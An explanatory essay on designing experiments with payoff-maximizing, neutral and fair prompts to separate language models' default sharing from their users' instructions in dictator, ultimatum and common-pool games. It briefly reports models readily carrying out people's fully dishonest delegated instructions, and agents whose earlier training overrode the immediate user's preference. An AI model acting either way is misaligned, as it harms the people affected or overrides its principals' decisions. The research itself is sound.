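# Telling a language model's own allocation tendencies from its user's instructions in dictator, ultimatum and common-pool games

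## The question and the three games

Economists have long studied how people share by having them play small games for money under fixed rules. Researchers have recently given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models increasingly make decisions for people whose interests may clash with someone else's. Suppose a model divides 100 dollars between two parties and keeps 80. Its user may have told it to get as much as it could, and it mostly complied. Or it may tend to keep 80 without any such instruction. A reader who sees only the split cannot tell which. The difference matters because a new instruction may fix the first case, while the second calls for retraining the model or using another one.

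### The rules

In the dictator game, the dictator divides a fixed sum between itself and a recipient, who must accept the split. A purely self-interested dictator gives nothing, because the recipient can neither punish nor repay it. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) therefore interpret any gift as a sign of another motive, such as generosity, fairness or concern for the other person.

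Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) summarized more than a hundred experiments, in which dictators gave an average of about 28 percent of the sum. About 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, so the rest gave roughly 44 percent on average. The economists Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reran Engel's analysis and found it robust, except that people give less when they can also take money from the recipient, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of reproductions. The 28 percent average is a useful human yardstick for a model's choices, but it comes from particular experiments and doesn't establish the right amount to give.

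In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses it. A refusal leaves both with nothing. If the two play once and care only about money, the responder should accept any positive offer, and the proposer, foreseeing this, should offer as little as possible. Human players depart from both predictions. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) averaged 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent of the sum and responders refused 16 percent of offers.

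An offer of 40 percent in an ultimatum game may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of refusal. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues tested this in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994) by running the ultimatum and dictator games, with and without real payment. When players earned real money, the results of the two games differed significantly, so fairness alone could not explain the offers.

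Fear of refusal can explain a generous offer in the ultimatum game only if the proposer loses something when the responder refuses. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) contains a version for language models in which only the responder loses money after a refusal. Convincing stories in which the proposer would lose its money too proved very hard to generate. A self-interested proposer faces the same choice in this version as in a dictator game, and fear of refusal can't explain a generous offer.

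In a common-pool game, several players draw on one resource, and what each takes reduces what is left for, or earned by, everyone. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had each model play as one of four group members. Each member may take between 0 and 30 tokens, and every token is worth less as the group's total rises. The group does best when each member takes about 11.5. A self-interested player who expects the other three to reason the same way takes about 18.4. When all four do this, nobody gains by taking less alone, but everyone earns less than they would at 11.5.

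*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes a simpler game, in which self-interest does lead players to take the maximum. Ten players may each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and whatever remains is tripled and divided equally among all ten. Taking all 10 earns a player the most whatever the others do, but the group does best if nobody takes any. A model that takes 18 of a possible 30 tokens in the four-player game may therefore be as self-interested as one that takes all 10 in this game.

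**Hoarding** means keeping more than an equal share of a divided sum, or taking more from a common pool than the group optimum allows. The word describes an amount and implies no motive.

### Who the model is playing for

In a human dictator game, the dictator acts for themselves and takes home the money they keep. A model can't take money home, so the experimenter has to specify whom it works for and who receives the share it keeps. The **principal** is the person or organization the model acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The **counterpart** is the other party in the game, who gives the model no instructions and whose payoff depends on the model's choice. The **beneficiary** is whoever receives the share the model keeps, which may be a named user, the model itself as a fictional player, or nobody.

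Experimenters often leave it unclear who benefits from the money a model keeps. One dictator prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) pairs the model with "another player", asks it to divide 100 dollars and refers to "your payoff", but no user stands to gain. A model that keeps 60 dollars under this prompt keeps them for a fictional player, and we don't know whether it would keep the same amount for a real client.

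The companies that build the models use the word "principal" in much the same sense. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests Claude should give weight to. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. This advice is sensible when both sides can bargain, but in a dictator game, where the counterpart cannot, it is consistent with more than one division of the 100 dollars.

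A model can receive instructions in two places. The **system prompt** is text that a developer or company deploying the model normally places before the conversation to set the model's role and limits. The **user prompt** is the message in the user's turn. An experimenter can put "maximize my payoff" in either place. A system prompt may also change the result without containing any such instruction. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models with eight system prompts, ranging from an empty one to the long ones that commercial chatbots use. Short, bland prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" mostly changed little, but the long prompt from the Chinese company DeepSeek made several models markedly more generous.

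### Why one condition cannot answer the question

An **instruction condition** is one version of the prompt (payoff-maximizing, neutral or fair) with the rules of the game held fixed. Most of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments comes from having only one instruction condition.

The model's choice to keep 80 dollars is compatible with several explanations. It may have followed an instruction, or it may have done what it does by default. It may have made a mistake, such as mixing up the two shares. Or it may have recognized a famous experiment and given the answer it thought the experimenter wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect when it happens in people.

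Fair choices are no easier to interpret than greedy ones. Most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested centered on an even split, well above what people give on average. The researchers call the possible explanations "numerous and difficult to isolate", and mention biases from training, a lack of self-interest or goals, and a habit of falling back on fairness as the safe answer. These causes would lead to very different behavior if a user wanted the money. A model with no goals of its own may give the user everything on request, whereas a model trained to prefer equal shares may resist.

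When a player's payoff depends on what others do, its choices also depend on how it expects them to behave. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that cooperation may come from concern for another player, an expectation that the favor will be returned, or a mistaken belief about the opponent. Apparent selfishness may come from a failure to plan ahead. An analyst who assumes that the model always chooses the best way to achieve its goals will therefore record some of its mistakes as preferences.

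The default may itself be a form of obedience. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for model behavior, describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" at what to do when the user or developer has stated no preference. If the training works as intended, a model that divides the money evenly under a neutral prompt may be guessing that its user would like to be fair. The even split would then be evidence of what the model assumes about its user, and not necessarily of any concern for the counterpart.

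According to the literature review in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), multiple studies found that models playing the responder in the ultimatum game refuse low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximizers. If one researcher used only an ordinary prompt and another used only the maximizing prompt, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model cares about fairness.

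### What three conditions identify

The remedy is to give the same model the same game under all three instruction conditions and compare its choices. The starting point is the model's **baseline disposition**, the distribution of its choices across many neutral wordings of the same game. The term refers only to behavior, not to inner wants. The **instruction effect** is the difference between the model's choices under an instruction and those under the neutral condition.

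Suppose the model that kept 80 dollars had been instructed to maximize its payoff. If it keeps 50 under neutral wordings, the instruction raised the amount by 30 dollars, and most people would attribute the 80 to the instruction. If it also keeps 80 under neutral wordings, the instruction added nothing, and the fair condition helps show whether 80 is its default. A model that drops to 50 when asked to be fair evidently can interpret the split and respond to instructions, so its 80 looks like a real default. One that still keeps 80 may be stuck on a number or may not have followed the rules, so its choices are poor evidence of any disposition toward sharing.

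Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, come close to this design. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, a dictator game under a neutral prompt and under two others that were identical except for describing the decision maker as "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away an average of 46.4 percent under the neutral prompt, 49.1 percent under the generous one and 22.1 percent under the selfish one. Relative to the neutral prompt, the generous prompt raised giving by 2.7 percentage points and the selfish prompt lowered it by 24.3 points. For this model, keeping about 80 dollars of 100 would be close to its average under the selfish prompt and far from its average under the neutral one. However, "You are a selfish decision maker" assigns a character and is not an order from a principal who will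 receive the money. A model might readily play a selfish character but still hesitate to act selfishly for a client.

A **fairness floor** is the smallest share that a model still leaves to the counterpart when an instruction or other pressure pushes it to leave nothing. The 22.1 percent figure is also not a fairness floor, because the selfish prompt didn't instruct the model to leave nothing and an average doesn't show the smallest shares.

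The comparison cannot uncover a preference that exists apart from any prompt, because models are sensitive to the wording and hints in even a neutral prompt. Montero-Porras and colleagues showed this by giving seven models a suggested number and measuring how much more probable that number became than in the same game without a suggestion. The same model could follow the suggestion heavily under one phrasing and hardly at all under a trivial rewording. They conclude that susceptibility is a property of the model and prompt together.

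The baseline is defined over many wordings because a model's allocations can change with the wording. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator instruction by hand and ran each ten times. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's V3 stayed close to an even split. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied a good deal, and it was far more generous when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. For Gemini, a baseline taken from one wording would have depended largely on which wording was chosen, and so would any instruction effect measured against it. Ten wordings are still only a sample of the possible ones, and somebody has to judge that they are neutral.

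The instruction effect also depends on how readily a model obeys, which is itself a product of training. OpenAI lists instruction-following among the behaviors it has to teach, and acknowledges that training can generalize in unintended ways. Two models with the same leaning toward even splits may therefore show different instruction effects because one developer trained harder for compliance. Training can also lead a model to act against the user's wishes. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Phelps and Ranson (2023) in which agents faced competing principals in an online shopping task, and stronger adherence to prior alignment (earlier training in how to behave) could override the immediate user's preference. If a model leaves the counterpart 20 dollars after its principal has told it to leave nothing, it may be following a norm of fairness, or it may just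 be poor at following instructions.

In these experiments, a model's "own" tendency can only mean the pattern of choices it shows when no instruction favors either side. Its developers' training shaped both that pattern and how far an instruction can move it.

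## How the instructions and the model's role are varied

An experimenter who compares three instruction conditions must first decide what each one contains. An instruction such as "be selfish and get me as much as you can" sets a goal, describes a character, names who gains and hints at disapproval. If the model then gives less, the experimenter can't tell from its answer which of these made the difference. Changing the model's role raises a similar problem, because turning a player into an adviser often changes the goal as well.

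### The parts of an instruction

The simplest instruction is a stated goal. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain over 100 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They ended the system prompt by telling the model to try to "earn as many points as possible". Once the rules are fixed, a goal like this has a best answer. In a dictator game, that answer is to give nothing, and an analyst can measure how far the model departs from it.

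A prompt with a trait word such as "selfish" has no best answer, because the model has to judge how little a selfish person would give. The "selfish" Llama model of Zhang and colleagues arguably followed its prompt even though it gave away about a fifth of the money, because people give more than that on average.

When a model acts for a client, a trait word like "selfish" also leaves unclear who should gain, since a selfish agent might look after itself at the client's expense. The word is also disparaging, and few clients would describe their own request that way. An instruction to maximize a user's payoff is therefore a different treatment. To compare the two directly, an experimenter needs four prompts: one with the trait word, one with the instruction, one with both and one with neither.

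A persona is a fuller description of a character. Early studies used personas to show that models could be steered at all. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) cites 2023 work by the economist John Horton in which a model told to care about equity chose equal outcomes. Also in 2023, Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and self-interested personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

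Detailed personas are a fairly unreliable way to change how models share. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) drew 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset and had models divide a pot of money as each of them. One was Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia with "Southern charm" and an occasional competitive streak. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in offers for Google's Gemma 3, but less than 6 percent for each of the six other models compared. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45 percent of the pot and only justified the offer in the language of professional values.

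Gemma 3's results also show why a persona is a poor neutral condition. When the prompt addressed the model as the divider, it offered nothing without a persona. Adding a persona raised its offers, even though descriptions like Kayla's include no opinion on how to divide money.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt that listed six earlier divisions of points between the model and another participant, labeled the type of person who makes such choices, and told the model to act accordingly. The models then played a game in which two players take turns, and each may either end the game with 75 percent of a growing sum or pass the decision to the other. Models given more prosocial profiles were generally less likely to stop and take the money. Because the prompt combined past choices, a label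 and an instruction, the experiment shows that the combination works but not which part is responsible.

The question itself can contain moral wording. Hosseini and Khanna asked models to determine the fairest allocation of several goods, which amounts to an instruction to be fair even though it looks like part of the task. Ordinary words about sharing may also have an effect. When Cook and colleagues disguised their dictator game as a currency trade, models generally offered less.

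A prompt can hint at an equal split without mentioning fairness. Researchers often add a sample answer to show the model what format to use. One of the shopping prompts in Gui and Toubia (2023), *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, ends with "Return example: purchase". A dictator prompt that ended with "example: 50" would suggest a division as well as a format. The order in which allocations are listed can also affect the model's choice. Saponara and colleagues gave models the same nine allocations in the usual order and in reverse. Reversing the list made choices less prosocial on average, but GPT-5.4's choices became more prosocial, so an experimenter can't correct for order by subtracting the same amount for every model.

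The last choice is whether to put the instruction in the system prompt or the user prompt. Cook and colleagues tried their personas in both places. Moving them changed Gemma 3's average offer by 18.5 percentage points and no other model's by more than 3. Both positions are realistic, since a company may write its goal into the system prompt while a client types a request into the chat. But if the payoff-maximizing instruction is in one prompt and the fair instruction is in the other, a difference between their results could come from the goal or from its position.

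### A matched set of prompts

The following set for one dictator game is an illustration and comes from no study. All three prompts share this text:

> You are acting for Maria. You will divide $100 between Maria and Daniel, who do not know each other. Maria receives whatever you do not give to Daniel. Daniel cannot refuse or change the division, and you will not deal with either of them again. [Instruction.] Answer with one whole number from 0 to 100, the number of dollars Daniel receives.

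Only the sentence in the place of the bracket changes.

| Condition | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Payoff-maximizing | Maria asks you to choose the division that earns her the most money. |
| Neutral | Maria asks you to choose the division. |
| Fair | Maria asks you to choose the division that is fairest to them both. |

The rules, names, sum and answer format are the same in every version. Maria is always the principal and the beneficiary, and she gives every instruction. No version includes a trait word or a sample number. The answer is always Daniel's share, so an analyst doesn't have to work out whose share the number refers to, although the model may still confuse the two shares.

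The fair instruction deliberately leaves "fairest" undefined so that the model has to use its own idea of fairness, which this condition is meant to measure. If Maria asked for an equal division instead, an answer of 50 would show only that the model can divide 100 by two.

The neutral instruction contains no goal, but the model is still assigned to act for Maria, which may lead it to allocate as if she wants more than half. An experimenter can estimate the size of this effect by adding a fourth prompt, in which the model works for neither person. If the model gives Daniel 50 dollars under that prompt and 35 when it acts for Maria under the neutral instruction, the 15-dollar difference comes from acting for her.

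### Why neutral has to be a set of wordings

A prompt can avoid setting a goal in many ways. It can say "Maria asks you to choose the division", or it can say that she leaves the decision to the model or asks it to settle how much each person gets. There is no rule for deciding which of these wordings is neutral.

Running a single wording many times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but any effect peculiar to that wording remains. If the average answers to different neutral wordings have a standard deviation of B dollars, and repeated answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of S dollars, then the overall average from W wordings run R times each has a variance of B²/W + S²/(W × R). For example, if B is 10 and S is 5, a hundred runs of one wording give a standard error of about 10 dollars, while ten runs of each of ten wordings give about 3.2 dollars for the same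 number of answers.

Einwiller and colleagues used a ten-by-ten design that they call LLM-ABS ("LLM agent behavior study"). They wrote the instructions themselves because they doubted that variants generated by a language model would be neutral. The standard setting was a sum of 10 dollars under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, one at a time. The eight units included liters of water and kilograms of rice.

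Even splits were most common in all these settings, and models that didn't split evenly usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the sum, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept the larger share more often than the others did. Gemini became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous.

Four of the eight system prompts were the long commercial ones. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini clearly more generous, while the Claude prompt changed little. Einwiller and colleagues also list Llama and DeepSeek's own model among those that the DeepSeek prompt made more generous. But elsewhere they report that the system prompts did not significantly alter Llama's splits and that DeepSeek's were close to even in every setting, so the evidence for these two is unclear. A model's baseline disposition therefore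 depends on its system prompt, and a company that tests a model under a one-line prompt and then deploys it under a long one may get a different division.

The models replied in free text, and each model then converted its own reply into numbers for what it had kept and given. If a model misreads a division the same way both times, the error goes undetected. The researchers also dropped refusals and invalid answers, so the averages cover only usable splits.

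The payoff-maximizing and fair conditions need the same variety of wordings as the neutral condition. The simplest way is to write each neutral prompt first, then make two more versions of it by adding each goal. The analyst can then calculate the instruction effect within each set of three and see whether it holds across wordings.

### Blinded and unblinded prompts

A **blinded** prompt describes only the model's own condition, as in most human experiments. An **unblinded** prompt also describes the design, for instance that the experimenter chose the condition at random. Blinding guards against demand effects in people, but Gui and Toubia argue that it can backfire with language models.

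A human participant brings an income, a home and memories to an experiment, but a model playing a participant has only the prompt and fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o mini play a shopper looking at 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices between zero and twice the regular price. They also asked it to fill in details such as what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. Both figures rose with the price in the prompt, so changing that price had unintentionally changed the imagined store and the shopper's past too. The simulated shoppers' willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, whereas 991 real people bought less as the price went up.

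The underlying problem is that one prompt can be read as two questions. "The product costs $5" may mean that someone has set the price at $5 to see what happens, or that the shopper is in a store where it happens to cost $5. Statisticians write the first as P(purchase | do(price)) and the second as P(purchase | price). The answers differ because prices ordinarily vary with many other things, such as the kind of store. Gui and Toubia call a prompt ambiguous when it fits two questions with different correct answers, and they point out that no improvement in the model can make a single response correct for both.

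The same objection applies to an instruction given to a dictator. When Maria asks for as much money as possible, the model may infer that she is poor, that Daniel is a business rival, or that he would do the same to her. Some of the instruction's effect would then come from these inferences rather than from obedience.

One response is to state the missing details, but this can distort the choice in another way. When Gui and Toubia told simulated buyers the price of a competing product, the buyers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. The competitor's price was meant to keep the background constant, but it ended up determining the decision. Likewise, a prompt that states Daniel's income to hold it fixed may lead the model to base the division mainly on income.

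Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model how the experiment is designed. In their unblinded prompt, they said that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and predictions of human purchases improved for every model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. The equivalent in a dictator game would be to tell the model that Maria's instruction was drawn at random from three.

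The case for disclosure is weaker here. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict accurately what people would do, whereas an experiment on instruction effects is meant to measure what the model itself does when a user instructs it. Real users don't choose their requests at random. If a user asks for as much as possible, a sensible assistant may well infer that the user needs money, and that inference is part of the behavior that matters in practice. A model that learns that three instructions are being compared may also exaggerate the differences between them.

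So far, studies that unblinded the prompt have also changed the model's role. Gui and Toubia's blinded prompt made the model a customer, and their unblinded prompt made it an expert in predicting customers. Saponara and colleagues likewise changed the role from a participant in an experiment to an expert predicting what a participant would choose. They tried both versions on a standard test of how much people care about others' earnings. It has six choices among divisions of points, and the score is the angle arctan((O − 50)/(S − 50)), where S is the average number of points chosen for oneself and O is the average for the other person. Averages of 80 for both give 45 degrees, which counts as cooperative, and averages of 85 for oneself and 50 for the other give zero, which counts as individualistic.

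With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 was self-interested as a participant and prosocial as a predictor. Most of the other seven models changed little between roles, and the default choices in the turn-taking game were fairly stable across the two prompts. As a predictor, GPT-5.4 was describing someone else, and it may expect people to choose more generously than it does for itself, so its shift doesn't necessarily show that disclosure made it kinder. Such predictions can't be used as a measure of a model's baseline disposition.

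It is sensible to use blinded prompts for the main comparison, then repeat it with one added sentence that discloses the random draw, without changing the role. If the instruction effect stays about the same, assumptions about Maria and Daniel probably weren't causing it. If it shrinks, they may have been, though the disclosure could also have weakened the instruction by making it seem less sincere.

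### Player, adviser, delegate, allocator

A model can take four roles in a division of money. As a player, it divides a sum between itself and someone else. As an adviser, it recommends a division to a person who then decides. As a delegate, it decides for a named user, as in the prompts about Maria. As an outside allocator, it divides money between other people without receiving a share or representing anyone.

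The model's role changes the consequences of a generous answer. A player that gives away half loses only imaginary money. A delegate that does so gives away its client's money without asking, while an adviser that suggests it leaves the client free to refuse. An outside allocator has no client, so no split it chooses is disloyal.

Cook and colleagues compared player roles with an adviser role, using ten models that anyone can download. Their dictator game is unusual because the recipient may refuse the proportion of the pot that the divider, Player A, offers. A refusal leaves Player A with the whole pot, while an accepted offer reduces Player A's share by the amount offered. Offering nothing therefore maximizes Player A's payoff, as in the ordinary game, but the mention of refusal may suggest the ultimatum game. The explanation that Microsoft's Phi 4 generated for an offer of 40 percent was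 that offers of 40 to 50 percent are "commonly accepted". This would be a good reason in an ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves the divider with nothing, but in this game Player A loses nothing if the recipient refuses.

The researchers collected 120 answers from each model, varying the perspective, the size of the pot and whether they asked for a rationale. They then fitted a linear regression with the adviser's perspective as the baseline, so each coefficient is the increase in the offer when the model is the divider instead. For Mistral Small 3.1, the coefficients were 0.151 when the recipient addressed the model directly and 0.429 when the prompt described the game from outside and told the model that it was Player A. For Llama 4 Scout, they were 0.453 and 0.434. Adding the coefficients to each model's adviser value gives the approximate offers below for prompts that did not ask for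 a rationale. These offers leave out the effect of the pot's size, which the researchers considered negligible.

| Model | Adviser to Player A | Divider addressed by the recipient | Told "You are Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | 15.9% | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 46.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | 29.2% | 51.2% |
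| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 36.1% | 44.3% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6% | 48.5% | 48.6% |
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 53.9% | 44.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 50.9% | 54.0% |

Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout thus recommended that Player A offer almost nothing, but offered far more when they were Player A themselves. The adviser prompt also reminded the model that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible, while neither divider prompt did. Because the role and the stated goal changed together, the goal alone might account for the whole difference, and the results don't show that advising someone else makes the models less generous. Testing an adviser with no stated goal and a Player A told to get as many points as possible would separate the two effects.

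The two divider prompts also differ in who receives the offer. In one, the user writes "A pot must be divided between us", and the model decides how much "to offer to me". A large offer in this version may come from fairness or from a habit of pleasing the user. The other version uses Player A and Player B, and the user has no stake. Mistral Small 3.1 gave the user less than it gave Player B, which is hard to explain by a wish to please, but Llama 4 Maverick offered the user about a fifth of the pot and Player B almost nothing.

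Mistral v0.3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, in the bottom rows of the table, advised Player A to give away about half the pot, even though the prompt stated that Player A wanted the most points. They may have put fairness above the stated goal, or they may not have understood the game. As a check, Cook and colleagues included a version in which the recipient picks either of the two shares, so an equal split is best even for a self-interested divider. All the models came fairly close to equal splits in this version, but a model that answers "half" in both games could be doing so out of habit rather than understanding.

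A model acting as an outside allocator has no stake of its own and no client to favor. Hosseini and Khanna asked four models from 2024 to distribute indivisible goods among people who valued them differently. In one of their examples, the first person values goods A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets C and the second gets A, each receives a value of 35 and B is wasted. If the first person gets A and C and the second gets B, they receive 80 and 40, which is unequal but better for both.

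People asked for the fairest allocation often accept some waste for the sake of equality, but the models rarely did. In one problem, 32.6 percent of human answers chose the perfectly equal allocation, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. But when Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of allocations, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70 percent of the time in all but one. These two models evidently picked out an equal allocation more easily than they constructed one. Dividing 100 dollars takes much simpler arithmetic, but an experiment that asks for a number in one condition and offers a menu in another would still mix the effect of the answer format with the effect of the condition.

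Hosseini and Khanna also varied the model's role without changing its goal. They gave the models two problems with the same structure and asked for the fairest allocation in each. The model was an outsider in one problem and a recipient in the other. Human answers did not differ significantly between the two, but the models' answers did. In further trials, the models sometimes favored themselves and sometimes sacrificed their own share for others. This is better evidence for an effect of the role itself than the comparison between adviser and Player A. However, it covers only the fair condition, so it doesn't show how a change of role affects a model told to maximize.

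### Who receives the model's share

A person bargaining with a delegate may take into account that the delegate's choices affect a real client. Fu and colleagues tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. Two players bargained over 100 points in up to three rounds of offers, and delay reduced the value of what they got. One group bargained with other people. A second group bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would be paid for the model's points. A third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the model's points could pay a real person, because each participant had a 50 percent chance of receiving the earnings of a model that had bargained with someone else.

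The human responders accepted 86.0 percent of the model's opening offers below 50 points when its earnings were worthless, and 97.6 percent when those earnings might go to another participant. They accepted 85.3 percent of such offers from human opponents. Responders were apparently less willing to refuse a low offer from the model when refusing could cost another participant money. People making opening offers gave the model about 38 points whether or not its earnings could pay someone, and gave human opponents an average of 41.7 points.

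GPT-5.4 behaved almost identically in the two groups. Its opening offer was 40 points in 128 of 130 cases when its earnings paid nobody and in 125 of 130 when they might pay a person. This doesn't show that the model is indifferent to who benefits, because Fu and colleagues gave it the same instructions in both groups and mentioned no beneficiary. The offers of 40 points don't measure generosity either, since the other player could refuse and make both sides wait. The experiment tests human behavior, but a test of models would need the same manipulation.

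In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how people delegate tasks to machines when cheating pays. Some participants had to spell out the rules for the machine to follow, while others chose its training data or set it a broad goal. Participants sought dishonest results more often when they didn't have to state exactly what they wanted. Language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out participants' fully dishonest written instructions.

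The task concerned honesty rather than sharing, but the difference between interfaces matters when designing a payoff-maximizing condition. "Get me as much as you can" and "give Daniel nothing" lead to the same division in a dictator game if the model obeys. The first instruction leaves the model to infer that Daniel should get nothing, and it may instead take Maria to mean "as much as is decent". The second rules out that reading, so a model that still gives Daniel 20 dollars has disobeyed an explicit order. An experiment should include both versions and report their results separately.

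An experiment can vary the beneficiary in the same way, keeping the instruction and the rules fixed. One version would pay Maria, a second would give the points to a fictional Player A, and a third would discard them. If a model instructed to maximize gives Daniel more in the third version than in the first, its response to the instruction depends on whether anyone gains from it. Results from games played for imaginary points would then understate how strongly the model favors a client with real money at stake.

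## Dictator games: calculating the instruction's effect

An instruction's effect is easiest to calculate in the dictator game, because giving nothing earns the principal the most whatever the model believes about the counterpart.

For example, the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave away 46.4 percent of the money under the neutral prompt, 49.1 percent under the generous one and 22.1 percent under the selfish one.

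### The share of the gap closed

Effects in percentage points are hard to compare across models, because a model that gives little by default has little room to give less. The **share of the gap closed** allows for this by dividing the instruction effect by the distance from the neutral choice to the payoff-maximizing benchmark:

> share of the gap closed = (neutral giving − giving under the instruction) ÷ (neutral giving − giving at the benchmark)

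Giving at the benchmark is zero, so the gap is the full 46.4 points given without the selfish prompt. The selfish prompt lowered giving by 24.3 points, which closed 52 percent of the gap (24.3 ÷ 46.4). A model that ignored the prompt would score 0 percent, and one that gave nothing would score 100 percent.

This 52 percent figure measures how one small model responded to a trait word, not to a client's request, and there is little reason to expect the same figure from another model. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, varied personas and framings in dictator games across several model families and found that behavior differed substantially between models and prompts, without a clear pattern.

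Zhang and colleagues calculated giving from the probabilities that the model assigned to its next token (the next piece of text, here a number), rather than from repeated answers. They kept the ten most likely tokens, discarded any that were not valid amounts, and averaged the rest, weighted by probability. This removes the randomness of sampling, but not the influence of the wording. The generous prompt also led to more giving than the selfish one in all eight other versions they tested, which changed the sum to 20, 70 or 128 dollars, replaced "selfish" with "egoistic", or rephrased the task.

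But the neutral average, which is the denominator of the calculation, comes from a single wording. If another neutral wording had produced an average of 40 percent, the same selfish average would have closed only 45 percent of the gap.

The measure becomes unreliable when neutral giving is close to zero. A model that gives 2 dollars by default and nothing under the instruction closes 100 percent of the gap, though its behavior has hardly changed. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the dictator game of Cook and colleagues even without a persona, so its share is zero divided by zero. An analyst cannot tell from its choices whether it would obey a request to maximize, because it already keeps everything. Analysts should always report the effect in points alongside the share.

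Averaging over wordings needs similar care. Suppose one neutral wording produces a gift of 50 dollars and its payoff-maximizing version produces 25, while another pair produces 10 and 0. The reductions are 50 and 100 percent, which average 75 percent. But total giving falls from 60 dollars to 25, a reduction of 58 percent. The second calculation is usually better because it stops a wording with a tiny gap from counting as much as one with a large gap.

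### What an average can hide

An average of 22.1 percent can result from very different behavior. The model might give about 22 of 100 dollars nearly every time, or it might give 50 dollars 44 percent of the time and nothing otherwise.

In the first case, the selfish prompt makes the model somewhat stingy toward everyone, and the smallest gift is about 22 dollars. In the second, 44 percent of the recipients still get half and the others get nothing. The share of the gap closed is 52 percent in both cases, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to a company that wanted to know how its model treats counterparts, and to anyone looking for a fairness floor.

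A steady gift of 22 dollars could be the model's estimate of what a selfish person gives, while a mixture of 50-dollar and 0-dollar gifts looks more like uncertainty about whether to follow the prompt.

A mixture can also arise when an experimenter uses several wordings, because the model might always give half under some and always give nothing under others. Anyone who knew the wording could then predict the model's answer, which they couldn't do if it switched between half and nothing under the same wording. These two cases look the same when the answers are pooled, so the experimenter has to break down the results by wording before calling the behavior random.

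Zhang and colleagues plot the whole distribution of giving as a smoothed curve, which is much more informative than the average. But smoothing spreads a spike at zero over neighboring amounts, so it helps to report separately how often the model gives nothing, exactly half, and something in between. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens also removes rare answers, which hardly affects the average but can hide an occasional gift of zero.

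### When the neutral answer is already an even split

The generous prompt raised giving by 2.7 points, and whether that is a weak response depends on what "generous" means. The model started 3.6 points below an even split, so the prompt closed 75 percent of the gap if "generous" means giving half, but only 5 percent of the 53.6-point gap if it means giving everything.

The effect of a fair instruction is also hard to identify when a model already gives half under neutral wordings. Such a model will probably give half when its principal asks for the fairest division, whether it obeys the instruction, ignores it, or simply divides every sum by two. The fair condition is informative for a model that keeps 80 dollars by default, but most models researchers have tested keep about 50 by default.

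Researchers can avoid this by choosing payoffs for which fairness and halving lead to different answers, for example by giving the two people unequal needs. The prompt about Maria and Daniel could add that Daniel needs 70 dollars for medicine and Maria needs 30 dollars for a train ticket. A model that gives Daniel 50 dollars under the neutral instruction and 70 under the fair one has responded to the instruction. A model that gives him 70 both times takes need into account by default. If it gives him 50 both times, the result is still ambiguous, because some people think equal amounts are fairest whatever the needs. Mentioning medicine may also affect the payoff-maximizing condition, since it gives the model a reason to resist Maria's request.

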